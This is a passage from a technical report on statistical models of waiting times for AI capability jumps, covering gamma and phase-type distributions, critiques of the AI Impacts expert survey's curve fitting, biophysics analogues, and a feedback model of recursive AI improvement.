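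Equal rates are a strong assumption because, for a given number of stages and mean wait, they produce the lowest possible CV and the lowest chance of very early arrival. Real projects tend to have a bottleneck. In the third row of the table, one stage takes up most of the wait, so the whole process behaves more like a single stage.

Independence fails when a shared factor, such as funding, computing power or better AI tools, speeds up or slows down every stage. In the fourth row, the pace is either fast for all three stages or slow for all three, and nobody knows which. The early probability is almost six times its value under strict independence, and an analyst who applied the 1/√k formula to the CV of 0.90 would infer little more than one stage.

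The evidence also suggests that rates are not constant, at least in calendar time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked researchers whether their area had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first. This is fairly weak evidence because people may remember recent progress better, but majorities also chose the second half in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

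More recently, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that progress at one company, Anthropic, has about doubled in speed. METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and it guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the whole field sped up once by such a factor and then stayed at the new pace, the wait would still follow an Erlang distribution with the same number of stages, and a 15-year mean would fall to between 5 and 11.5 years. If each advance instead speeds up work on the next, the stages no longer have equal rates and the Erlang formula no longer holds.

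When waiting times are measured in calendar years, growing research effort alone can lower the coefficient of variation as much as extra stages would. Measuring time in units of research effort would remove some of this effect.

The fixed number of stages is the hardest assumption to check. It requires someone to know at the start how many advances are missing, and that number can't change as the field learns more. Researchers often discover the next obstacle only after overcoming the current one.

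### Three uses of the same curve

AI forecasters use the gamma distribution for three separate purposes. In a stage model, it describes the total waiting time, and the shape parameter is the number of steps that remain. As a convenient curve, it is fitted to a few known points, and the shape parameter is whatever gives the closest fit. As a prior, it describes uncertainty about the rate of a memoryless process, and the resulting waiting time has a heavy tail instead of a gamma's thin one. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* similarly puts a beta distribution on the unknown chance that one trial succeeds.

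A gamma distribution's shape parameter does not have to be a whole number. Replacing (k − 1)! in the density with the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, gives a valid density for any positive shape. When the shape is below 1, the hazard falls over time instead of rising, which no sequence of stages can produce. A fitted shape of 0.4 or 2.7 can describe data well, but it can't be interpreted as a number of stages.

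Analysts also borrow the gamma distribution from one another as a convenient choice. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson describes fitting a gamma to each individual AGI forecast before combining them for Epoch's review of AI timelines. Atkinson credits the general approach to AI Impacts, whose survey is the best-known use of the gamma in this field.

### The gamma in the expert survey

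AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks researchers when AI will reach milestones such as high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to become that likely, while the other half receive three dates and estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached by each.

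Grace and colleagues turned each respondent's three points into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, and averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence, the answers of 1,714 respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Full curves let analysts combine the two halves of the survey, whose respondents answered different questions, and compare rounds that asked about different calendar years.

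Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that none of the earlier analyses had given a reason for choosing the gamma. The respondents had not chosen it either, since they entered only numbers and never saw the curve.

The shape of a gamma distribution fitted to the survey's answers has no meaning as a count of missing advances. Among respondents who supplied years for high-level machine intelligence, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and a mean of about 25 years fits these medians very closely, giving 4.9, 20 and 53 years. Read as a stage model, however, it would mean that one and a half advances were missing, which nobody in the survey had claimed.

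Many individual answers fit less well, because the gamma's two parameters can match only two points exactly. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 50. They might think that current methods will probably succeed soon, but that the wait will be very long if those methods fail. The first two answers determine a gamma with a shape of about 4.5. This curve reaches 90% in less than 18 years and exceeds 99.99% by year 50, so it nearly eliminates the 10% chance the respondent gave to a wait of more than 50 years.

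Adamczewski found a similar error in the real data. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted gamma gave it a 99.98% chance. Where the gamma fitted badly, it tended to match two of the three answers and miss the other by a wide margin. The missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% point.

Adamczewski blames much of this on how the earlier analysts measured error. They minimised the squared difference between stated and fitted probabilities, which penalises a ten-point error equally anywhere on the scale. Fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% is therefore penalised about as much as fitting 60% to a stated 50%. Log loss, which Adamczewski recommends, penalises the first error more than 25 times as heavily as the second. Switching to log loss removed the most extreme errors, although it can't make a gamma distribution pass through three arbitrary points.

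In Adamczewski's informal check, squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses. Yet the combined forecast hardly changed when he switched to log loss, or when he replaced the gamma with a Weibull, a generalised gamma, or his own proprietary curves, which pass through all three points. This is probably partly because most of the original fits were acceptable, but Adamczewski writes that he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

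The framing of the questions affected the survey's headline numbers far more than the choice of curve did. Asking about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. Respondents who gave probabilities put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, twice as far as those who gave years.

That reassurance depends on how the analyst combines the curves. Suppose ten respondents say 90% and the fit changes one of these answers to 99.98%. The average probability rises only to 91%, but the geometric mean of the odds, the method in Atkinson's comment, gives nearly 95% because it is more sensitive to extreme forecasts. An analyst who uses that method has much more reason to worry about a badly fitting gamma.

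A close match between the gamma and the survey's combined forecast would not be evidence that AI capabilities arrive in stages. The combined curve averages many different gammas and is not itself a gamma. It is also based on researchers' beliefs rather than observed waits.

The journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, from October 2025, still fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers even after the criticism, though it covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds, but the code can fit either kind of curve, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods does not discuss the choice. Comparing the 2024 results with earlier ones therefore requires checking which curve and which average produced them.

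### An explanation or a smoother

Adamczewski accepts that a strong theoretical reason can justify a curve that overrides some of a respondent's answers. For the gamma, that reason would be a stage model. But even a respondent who believed in exactly three equal stages would need to be sure of the stages' rate, because uncertainty about it would make the forecast a mixture of gammas rather than a single gamma.

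A gamma distribution can explain a set of waits if researchers name the stages before fitting the curve and can observe when each one finishes. The fitted shape should then be close to the number of named stages, provided time is measured in units that keep the stages' rates roughly constant. Completing one stage in advance should lower the shape by one and shorten the mean wait by that stage's mean duration. Gopalani and Hu intervened in a similar way by giving their network the finished attention pattern, and the plateau disappeared, but they did not measure a distribution of waits.

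Such a test needs a lot of data. If the true process has three equal stages, the standard error of the fitted shape is about 0.8 with 25 complete waits and 0.4 with 100, so even 100 waits would only just distinguish three stages from two. Researchers can collect that many from small training runs, but not from jumps that happen once to a whole field. For those jumps, a stage model can only represent a belief about which steps are still missing.

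A gamma distribution used only for smoothing needs no theoretical justification, but it is reliable only between the points it was fitted to. Fitting a different family to the same points helps show how much the answer depends on the choice of distribution. For example, a gamma and a log-normal can both pass through a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20 years. Within one year, the gamma gives a chance of about 1% and the log-normal about 0.3%. The gamma reaches 90% after about 53 years and the log-normal after 80. A survey that needs the one-year probability should ask respondents for it directly.

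## Fitting phase-type and mixture models

An Erlang distribution allows only one route to a jump, through a fixed number of equal stages. Phase-type distributions keep the memoryless steps but allow other routes. The process moves between hidden states, called phases, until it reaches an end state, which is the jump. Some phases may be slower than others, and the process may skip phases, go back to earlier ones or start in any of them. An observer sees only the total time until the jump.

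### Starting probabilities and transition rates

A phase-type distribution with n phases has a row vector α, which lists the probability of starting in each phase, and an n × n matrix T of rates. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j of T is the rate of moving from phase i to phase j. Each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that phase, either for another phase or for the jump. The exit rates from each phase to the jump are therefore $q = -T\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

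Take the earlier project with two stages that average five years each, and suppose there is a 30% chance that the first stage alone turns out to be enough. Then

$$\alpha = (1,\ 0), \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0.14 \\ 0 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.06 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The process leaves the first phase at a total rate of 0.2 per year, moving to the second phase at 0.14 per year and straight to the jump at 0.06 per year.

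The survival function and density look like those of the exponential, with a matrix in place of the rate:

$$S(t) = \alpha\, e^{Tt}\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad f(t) = \alpha\, e^{Tt}\, q.$$

The matrix exponential is the sum $I + Tt + (Tt)^2/2! + \dots$. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process that began in phase i is in phase j at time t. The formula for S(t) therefore adds up the probabilities of being in each phase at time t. In the example, it gives $S(t) = e^{-0.2t}(1 + 0.14t)$. The chance of a jump in the first year is 6.7%, compared with 1.8% if the project always needs both stages.

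He (2021), in *Bounds on the Mean and Squared Coefficient of Variation of Phase-Type Distributions*, gives the standard formulas for the mean and the squared CV:

$$\text{mean} = -\alpha T^{-1}\mathbf{1}, \qquad \text{CV}^2 = \frac{2\,\alpha T^{-2}\mathbf{1}}{(\alpha T^{-1}\mathbf{1})^2} - 1.$$

For the project with a possible shortcut, they come to 8.5 years and 0.66.

Most applications use one of a few simple layouts. Technion's lecture notes *Modelling and Design of Service-Time; Phase-Type Distributions* (1997) cover all five in the table.

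| Form | Route to the jump | CV squared with n phases |
|---|---|---|
| Erlang | Equal phases, one after another | 1/n |
| Unequal stages in series | The same, but each phase has its own rate | Between 1/n and 1 |
| Coxian | Phases in series, with a possible exit to the jump after any of them | 1/n or more, and can exceed 1 |
| Hyperexponential | One phase drawn at random, then straight to the jump | 1 or more |
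| Mixture of Erlangs | One chain of equal phases drawn at random | 1/n or more, and can exceed 1 |

The completion time of the project with the shortcut has a Coxian distribution. If a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, the time until a randomly chosen task is solved has a hyperexponential distribution. This is also a mixture distribution, because the choice of task sets the rate and the wait is then drawn from an exponential distribution with that rate.

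### What the flexibility costs

A phase-type distribution with enough phases can approximate any distribution of positive waiting times as closely as one likes. The Technion notes explain why in two steps. First, a distribution over a finite list of possible waits, such as 3, 7 and 20 years with suitable probabilities, can approximate any other if the list is long enough. Second, an Erlang distribution with many fast stages can approximate each wait on the list, because its CV shrinks towards zero as the number of stages grows. A mixture of these Erlangs therefore approximates the whole distribution.

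That argument uses many phases. A single nearly fixed wait with a CV of 0.1 takes 100 of them. If every phase can lead to every other, a model with n phases and one end state needs n² + n − 1 parameters, according to *Multi-Absorbing Phase-Type Distributions for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data* (Qiao, Surya and colleagues, 2026). That is 19 parameters for four phases and 109 for ten. The shape of the distribution depends on at most 2n − 1 independent numbers, or 7 and 19 in these cases, so most of the parameters are redundant. A Coxian model has exactly 2n − 1 parameters, which makes it a sensible default.

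Even a Coxian model can need many phases when its natural shape doesn't match the data. In *matrixdist*, a paper on their model-fitting software, Bladt and Yslas (2021) approximated a bell curve cut off at zero. A ten-phase Coxian model took 131 seconds to fit. A two-phase model whose rates grow exponentially over time took 1.3 seconds and fitted better. *An approach to non-homogenous phase-type distributions through multiple cut-points* (2025) reports a reduction from 24 parameters to 4 on one data set by letting the rates change at three set times. The true reduction is slightly smaller because the analysts also chose those times by searching for the best fit.

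### A lower bound on the number of phases

For decades, mathematicians tried to find an arrangement of n phases that would give more regular waits than Erlang's simple chain, for instance by adding loops. Aldous and Shepp proved in *The least variable phase type distribution is erlang* (1987) that none exists. For every phase-type distribution with n phases,

$$\text{CV}^2 \ge \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{\text{CV}^2}.$$

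A squared CV of 0.4 therefore requires at least 2.5 phases, which rounds up to three. It is also consistent with thirty, because unequal rates, loops and shortcuts all make waits less regular. The three stages in the previous section, averaging 12, 1.5 and 1.5 years, have a squared CV of 0.66, so the bound would show only that there are at least two.

The bound also assumes constant transition rates on the chosen clock. O'Cinneide (1991), in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, extended the theorem to a stricter comparison of variability but found a counterexample in a broader family of distributions. This suggests that the result depends on memoryless movement between states. The assumption of constant rates easily fails in calendar time, because growing research effort raises the rates and so lowers the CV without adding phases.

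Sampling error can also lead an analyst to fit too many phases. With only 25 waits from a process with three equal stages, estimates of 1/CV² are often above 3, and rounding them up gives four phases.

### Matching a mean and a CV

Sometimes a forecaster has only a mean and a coefficient of variation (CV), perhaps from a published summary. Suppose the mean wait is 6 years and the squared CV is 0.4. A two-stage Erlang has a squared CV of 0.5 and a three-stage Erlang has 0.33, so neither fits, but a mixture of the two with a shared rate λ can match both the mean and the squared CV.

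Let p be the probability of two stages. The average number of stages is 3 − p, so the mean wait is (3 − p)/λ. The variance has a part from the durations of the stages, (3 − p)/λ², and a part from the uncertain number of stages, p(1 − p)/λ². Together they make (3 − p²)/λ², which gives

$$\frac{3-p^2}{(3-p)^2} = 0.4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1.4p^2 - 2.4p + 0.6 = 0.$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.30, and matching the mean then gives λ = (3 − 0.304)/6 ≈ 0.449 per year. The fitted model is an Erlang-2 with probability 0.30 and an Erlang-3 with probability 0.70. The same method works for any squared CV below 1, using the two neighbouring Erlangs whose squared CVs lie on either side of it. For a squared CV above 1, a two-phase hyperexponential is enough.

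Other distributions have the same mean and CV, including a gamma with shape 2.5 and a distribution with three stages in series that average 1.37, 1.37 and 3.26 years.

| Model with mean 6 years and CV squared 0.4 | Jump within 1 year | Within 6 years | After more than 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Erlang-2 and Erlang-3 | 3.0% | 58% | 7.5% |
| Gamma with shape 2.5 | 2.5% | 58% | 7.5% |
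| Three unequal stages | 1.8% | 59% | 7.4% |

The choice among these three matters quite a lot for a question about next year, and even more for shorter deadlines, because only the mixture has a route of just two stages. It hardly matters for a question about the next six or twelve years.

### Fitting to waits, including unfinished ones

Anyone who could watch the hidden process would find the rates by simple division. The rate from phase i to phase j would be the number of moves between them divided by the total time spent in phase i. Since nobody sees the moves, the standard method, expectation-maximisation (EM), fills them in with their expected values:

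1. Guess the starting probabilities and rates.
2. For each observed wait, calculate the expected number of moves between each pair of phases and the expected time in each phase, given the current guess.
3. Divide expected moves by expected times to get new rates, and update the starting probabilities in the same way.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

For a censored run, only step 2 changes. The analyst infers the probable hidden path given that no jump had occurred when observation stopped, rather than given a jump at time t.

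With a single phase, the procedure reduces to one formula. Of the five invented runs from the start of the report, four had completed waits totalling 25 thousand steps, and the fifth was stopped at 5 thousand. If the current guess for the mean is m thousand steps, the stopped run's expected total wait is 5 + m, so the new guess is (25 + 5 + m)/5 = 6 + m/5. Starting from 6.25, the average of the completed waits, the guesses run 7.25, 7.45, 7.49 and settle at 7.5, the same answer we got by dividing the total time waited by the number of jumps.

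The method also handles waits known only to fall within an interval, and again only step 2 changes (*Fitting inhomogeneous phase-type distributions to data*, 2020). Researchers who can date a jump only to the gap between two saved copies of a network can therefore enter the whole gap instead of its midpoint.

Qiao and colleagues allow several end states, so their model covers both when and how a process ended. They apply it to patients leaving intensive care, but a training run that can either jump or collapse has the same structure. Treating collapse as a second end state removes the need to assume that collapse is unrelated to progress towards a jump. Any estimate of when a collapsed run would have jumped still depends on the model's assumptions about the phases.

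EM never makes the fit worse between iterations, but it can get stuck at a local optimum, so analysts should run it from many starting guesses. Bladt and Yslas point out that any rate that starts at zero stays at zero, so an analyst can impose a Coxian or series layout by setting the right rates to zero at the start.

### Choosing the number of phases

Adding phases never worsens the best possible fit to the data used for fitting, so that fit can't determine how many phases to use. A better test is to fit each model to part of the data and score it on the rest. A held-out run that jumped at time t contributes log f(t) to the score, and one censored at time c contributes log S(c). The analyst repeats this with different parts held out, then chooses the smallest number of phases whose total score is close to the best. Training runs from the same starting weights should stay in the same part,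 because they tend to finish at similar times and splitting them up would make a model look better than it is.

Many analysts instead use the information criteria AIC and BIC, which subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood for each parameter. The two can lead to opposite choices. Bladt and Yslas fitted two heavy-tailed models to 1,500 insurance claims. The four-phase model had six more parameters than the single-phase model, and its log-likelihood was 8.4 higher. The penalty for the extra parameters is 6 under AIC and about 22 under BIC, so an analyst using AIC would choose the larger model and one using BIC would choose the smaller. Bladt and Yslas advise great caution with such criteria, because redundant parameters make the penalties hard to interpret.

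The best number of components also depends on how much data there is. Rivera, Hofmann and Nemenman (2020), in *Inferring phenomenological models of first passage processes*, fitted mixtures of gamma distributions to the intervals between electrical spikes in a monkey's neuron. They chose the number of components by a Bayesian method that automatically penalises complexity. This gave two components with 1,000 intervals, four with 5,000, and five from 10,000 up to the full set of 28,966. The larger samples revealed finer details of the same neuron's behaviour. With only fifty waits for an AI capability, the data will probably support one component or perhaps two, however complex the true process is.

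### Different diagrams with the same waits

Two different processes can give exactly the same distribution of waits. In the first, half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with a mean wait of one year, and half are hard, with a mean of ten. Each task has a constant hazard. In the second, all tasks are alike. All pass through a stage averaging one year, after which 55% are solved and the other 45% need a further stage averaging ten years.

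This is because a slow exponential wait can always be rewritten as a fast stage followed, most of the time, by a slow one. A ten-year exponential wait has the same distribution as a one-year stage that ends in success with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a ten-year stage. Applying this to the hard half of the benchmark gives a success probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

The two-moment example has the same ambiguity. Its fitted mixture could describe a project that needs two stages in some possible worlds and three in others, or one in which a third stage follows the second 70% of the time. The order of stages in a series also doesn't affect the total waiting time.

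For this reason, Qiao and colleagues treat the fitted distribution, not the diagram behind it, as the result of the analysis. A forecaster who only wants the chance of a jump by some date loses little by this, but it matters far more to someone who wants to know what would speed up the jump. On the mixed benchmark, a hard task's first year is no different from its later ones. In the version with stages, a lab that saw a task finish its first stage unsolved would know that ten more years were likely. Telling the two versions apart requires observing partial progress, or how waits change when someone alters the conditions.

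### Hidden steps in molecular motors

Biophysicists have long tried to infer the number of hidden steps in a process from waiting times, with much more data than AI forecasters have. Molecular motors are proteins that move along filaments or DNA in small visible steps, powered by a fuel molecule called ATP. Between these steps, the motor goes through chemical changes that are harder to observe. *Dwell Time Distributions of the Molecular Motor Myosin V* (Bierbaum and Lipowsky, 2013) models the pause between steps as the time a memoryless process takes to cross a network of states and reach an end state, so the pause has a phase-type distribution.

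*Mechanistic constraints from the substrate concentration dependence of enzymatic fluctuations* (Moffitt, Chemla and Bustamante, 2010) uses 1/CV² as a strict lower limit on the number of hidden states, which is the Aldous–Shepp bound applied to enzyme kinetics. The limit can fall well short of the true number. *Kinetic and structural mechanism for DNA unwinding by a non-hexameric helicase* (Carney, Ma and colleagues, 2021) studies UvrD, a protein that unwinds DNA about three base pairs per visible step. UvrD probably uses one ATP per base pair, so about three binding events should come before a typical step. Yet 1/CV² rose only from about 1 to about 2 as the steps got larger, and stayed below 3 for steps of three base pairs. The paper concludes that one or two slow bindings take up most of the pause before a step.

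Floyd, Harrison and van Oijen (2010), in *Analysis of kinetic intermediates in single-particle dwell-time distributions*, used simulations to show that variation in a rate can mask even slow intermediate steps. In the model of *Emergence of Dynamic Cooperativity in the Stochastic Kinetics of Fluctuating Enzymes* (2016), slow changes in an enzyme's shape alter its working rate and push the squared CV above 1 when there are few enzymes. The lower bound on the number of states is then one.

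The density at very short waits shows how many intermediate states lie on the shortest route to the end. If there are j, the density grows like $t^j$ at first, because longer routes take too many moves to contribute. On logarithmic axes, this early part is a straight line with slope j. In the two-moment mixture, the slope would be 1 because the shortest route has two stages. The CV still requires at least three phases, because it sets a minimum for the total number of phases, not just those on the shortest route.

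Thorneywork, Gladrow and colleagues (2020), in *Direct detection of molecular intermediates from first-passage times*, tested the slope on systems whose intermediate states they already knew. They timed tiny particles escaping from a channel containing a row of traps made with focused light. Particles crossing one, two or three intermediate traps gave slopes of about 1, 2 and 3. In a second system, a strand of DNA hopped between footholds inside a pore. The 161 two-hop waits and 87 three-hop waits gave the expected slopes, but the 35 four-hop waits were too few to test the slope. When the traps were removed and particles drifted freely, the straight section disappeared.

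That last result is relevant to neural networks because Gopalani and Hu saw attention shift gradually during a plateau, and continuous progress of this kind might produce no straight section either. The slope could therefore help distinguish real stages from smooth hidden progress. Estimating it requires a great many very short waits, however, as Rivera and colleagues note in the published version of *Inferring phenomenological models of first passage processes*. With three equal stages, only 0.4% of waits are shorter than a tenth of the mean, and the slope has already dropped from 2 to 1.7 at that point. A data set of 100 training runs would usually contain no wait that short.

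Extra observations help more than extra analysis of the same waits. *From observed transitions to hidden paths in Markov networks* (Maier, Seifert and van der Meer, 2025) reconstructs hidden networks from the times between visible transitions. In one example, only one connection between states was visible, and three different networks fitted the data. In another, two visible connections were enough to recover all six states and the links between them. Changing the conditions can also separate rival explanations. *How kinesin waits for ATP affects the nucleotide and load dependence* (Takaki, Mugnai and colleagues, 2019) compares two accounts of how the motor kinesin waits for ATP, its fuel. Both predict the same distribution of distances travelled, but they predict different changes in the CV as the load and ATP supply vary. The equivalent for a training run would be to repeat it with, say,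 different amounts of data and measure how the mean and CV change.

### Exponential waits with an uncertain rate

A hyperexponential distribution draws the rate from a short list. If the rate can take any positive value, a gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe it. Suppose each wait is exponential with rate λ, and λ itself has a gamma distribution with shape c and rate b. Averaging the exponential survival function over all possible values of λ gives

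$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{b^c \lambda^{c-1} e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(c)}\,d\lambda = \left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^{c}.$$

The integral is easy because $e^{-\lambda t}$ and $e^{-b\lambda}$ combine into $e^{-(b+t)\lambda}$, which leaves another gamma density with b + t in place of b. The result is the Lomax distribution, a power law that starts at zero. Its hazard is

$$h(t) = \frac{c}{b+t},$$

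which falls, as on a benchmark of easy and hard tasks, because the cases still waiting are increasingly those with low rates. After t units without a jump, the rate has a gamma distribution with shape c and rate b + t, whose mean is exactly h(t).

The same algebra applies to a single wait with an unknown rate. The forecaster starts as if they had already seen c jumps in b years, and each further year without a jump adds one to b. With c = 2 and b = 10 years, the hazard starts at 0.2 per year and the mean wait, b/(c − 1), is 10 years. After ten years without a jump, the hazard is 0.1 per year and the expected further wait is 20 years. If c is 1 or less, the mean wait is infinite.

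A forecaster can model stages with an uncertain pace by giving them all the same random speed. *Continuous scaled phase-type distributions* (2021) develops the general version, in which a random factor scales the whole phase-type waiting time, and fits it by EM. With two or more stages in series and a gamma-distributed rate, the hazard starts at zero, rises as the stages progress, and later falls because a long wait without a jump suggests that the pace is slow.

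### Tails that always end up exponential

A finite phase-type model has an exponential tail, however many phases it has. After a long enough wait, the process is almost certainly in its slowest part, so the hazard and the expected further wait both approach constants. The Lomax distribution avoids this only because its rate can be arbitrarily close to zero, which would take infinitely many phases to reproduce.

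The difference can be impossible to detect in the data. The table compares the Lomax with c = 2 and b = 10 to a two-phase hyperexponential in which 72% of waits average 4.6 years and 28% average 19.7 years. Both models give the same probabilities of waiting longer than 10, 20 and 30 years.

| Years without a jump | S(t), Lomax | S(t), two phases | Further wait, Lomax | Further wait, two phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
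| 10 | 25% | 25% | 20 years | 15 years |
| 30 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 40 years | 19 years |
| 60 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 70 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 110 years | 20 years |

At 30 years the two models give the same proportion of waits lasting that long, but the expected remaining wait is twice as long under one as under the other. Adding a third, slower phase would improve the match for a few more decades, after which the fit would fail in the same way. A phase-type fit is therefore reasonable for forecasts within the range of the observed waits, but not for a capability that has already taken longer than nearly every case in the data.

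Bladt and Yslas offer a way round this by running the phases on a different clock. If R(t) is the amount of clock time that has passed by date t, the survival function becomes

$$S(t) = \alpha\, e^{T R(t)}\,\mathbf{1}.$$

With one phase and R(t) as cumulative research effort, this is the formula from the discussion of clocks. A clock that slows in proportion to the time already passed gives a power-law tail, while one that speeds up exponentially gives a tail thinner than any exponential. But the choice of clock now determines the tail, and the data may provide little evidence about it. In the insurance example, both models used a slowing clock, but going from one phase to four raised the estimated power of the tail from about 1.1 to 1.5, which makes extreme values noticeably rarer.

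Standard phase-type models assume that every run eventually jumps. If some runs may never jump, an analyst can add a second end state for permanent failure. However, the analyst can rarely tell from the observed waits alone whether a run has reached that state or is only in a very slow phase.

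## When the number of stages is not fixed

If waits follow an Erlang model with a fixed number of stages, k, then 1/CV² equals k. It is also the shape parameter of the gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the waits. But 1/CV² can be calculated for any set of waits, including waits from a process with an uncertain number of stages, infinitely many stages or none. It is better called the "apparent number of stages", because it may have little to do with the true number.

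### Unknown and random counts

Suppose a project needs either two or eight memoryless stages, with equal probability, and each stage averages one year. The mean wait is five years. The stages' random durations contribute 5 to the variance, and the uncertain count contributes 9, because two and eight are each three away from five. The total is 14, so the apparent number of stages is 5²/14, or about 1.8. In general, if the count has mean m and variance v, the apparent number is m²/(m + v).

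A gamma distribution with this mean and variance also gets the timing wrong. It puts the chance of a jump within six months at 2.5%, while the true chance is 4.5%. Its hazard can only rise, whereas the project's hazard rises to 0.22 per year after about 15 months, falls to 0.13 around year four and then rises again. The hazard falls because a long wait makes it more likely that the project has eight stages. After two years without a jump, that probability has risen from 50% to 71%, and the expected remaining wait is 4.7 years, barely less than at the start.

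The table compares four beliefs about the count. The average is five one-year stages in every case.

| Number of stages | Apparent number | Jump within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five | 5 | 0.02% |
| Anything from one to nine, equally likely | 2.1 | 5.6% |
| Two or eight, with even odds | 1.8 | 4.5% |
| After each stage, a 20% chance that it was the last | 1 | 9.5% |

Someone who believes that about five advances are missing, but would not be surprised if only two were, should therefore give a very early jump a much higher probability than the five-stage model does.

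The last row describes a field in which researchers discover the next obstacle only after overcoming the current one. Each stage finishes at a rate of one per year and has a one-in-five chance of being the last. The hazard of the jump is therefore always 0.2 per year, and the wait is exponential with a mean of five years. The project goes through five stages on average, but no one could detect them from any amount of data on total waits.

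### Parallel needs and rival routes

Suppose a jump needs three advances, all pursued from the start, with independent, memoryless waiting times that each average one year. Any of the three could finish first, so the first arrives at a rate of three per year. Because the waits are memoryless, the other two each still have an expected wait of one year, so the next arrives at a rate of two per year and the last at a rate of one. The total wait has the same distribution as the total time for three successive stages with rates 3, 2 and 1.

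Its mean is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.83 years and its variance is 1/9 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.36, so the apparent number of stages is 2.5. The gap between the true and apparent numbers grows with the number of needs. A hundred parallel needs would take 5.2 years on average and look like about 16 stages, because most of them finish early and the wait depends mainly on the last few.

Rival routes can have the opposite effect. If any one of several advances is enough, the fastest determines the wait. With single-stage routes the hazards simply add up, so three routes averaging 15 years each give an exponential wait averaging five. The result is less obvious when each route has stages of its own. Suppose ten groups independently pursue ten different methods, each of which needs three one-year stages. The jump is still to come at time t only if all ten groups are unfinished, so

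$$S(t) = \left[e^{-t}\left(1 + t + \frac{t^2}{2}\right)\right]^{10}.$$

A single route would take three years on average, but the fastest of the ten takes just under one. The apparent number of stages is about 5, although no group completes more than three. As more such routes are added, the apparent number approaches 7.6. Competition makes the waits more regular by removing the slow cases. Regular waits can therefore come from either many competing groups or a long list of obstacles.

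### Steady drift without stages

Progress may also be continuous. Suppose a hidden score starts at zero, drifts upwards at an average rate μ with random ups and downs, and produces a jump when it first reaches a threshold a. If the variance of the score's change grows by σ² per unit of time, the wait has an inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

$$f(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right).$$

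Its mean is a/μ, and

$$\text{CV}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{a\mu}.$$

For example, suppose the threshold is 10 points, the drift is 2 points a year and the variance is 4 per year. The mean wait is five years and the squared CV is 4/20 = 0.2, so the process looks as if it has five stages. Raising the threshold to 20 points would double the apparent number of stages to ten, even though the score moves in the same way. An analyst who defines the jump by a higher pass mark could therefore infer extra stages that don't exist.

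| Mean wait of five years, CV² of 0.2 | Within six months | Within 2.5 years | After more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal stages | 0.02% | 11% | 2.9% |
| Noisy drift | 0.00000002% | 8% | 3.4% |

The two models give nearly the same probabilities except for very short and very long waits. A six-month wait is less likely under the drifting score, which would have to gain ten points in that time when it normally gains about one, give or take 1.4, whereas five stages can all happen to be quick. No realistic data set would contain waits short enough to show this difference. As the wait grows very long, the expected remaining wait approaches one year for the five stages and two years for the drifting score.

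Drift seems a natural description of the small transformer in Gopalani and Hu's experiment, because its attention shifted gradually during the plateau. But the inverse Gaussian assumes a constant average drift. If the drift is zero, the score still reaches the threshold eventually, but the mean wait is infinite. If the drift is negative, some runs never reach it.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

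In all the processes so far, progress does not change the pace of later progress. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, so better AI finds the next improvement sooner. Improvements arrive one at a time after memoryless waits. When capability is A, the next improvement arrives at a rate proportional to $A^{\varepsilon}$, where ε measures the strength of the feedback. Each improvement multiplies A by some factor.

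In their main example, every improvement doubles capability and ε is 0.39, a value based on the central estimates in a working paper by Chan and colleagues. Each doubling multiplies the rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long on average. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next ones take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on. These durations form a geometric series, so infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

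$$\frac{4.5}{1 - 0.763} = 19.0 \text{ months}.$$

Li and colleagues use the term "explosion time" for the moment when the series ends. They prove that this time is certain to be finite if ε is positive and certain to be infinite otherwise, whatever the sizes of the improvements.

Infinite capability is impossible, and Chan and colleagues treat it as the point where their model breaks down. The time to reach that point still indicates when large finite gains would arrive, because the first nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, take 17.3 of the 19 months on average.

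The variances of the durations form another geometric series. If q is the ratio of each average duration to the one before, here 0.763, then

$$\text{CV}^2 = \frac{1-q}{1+q},$$

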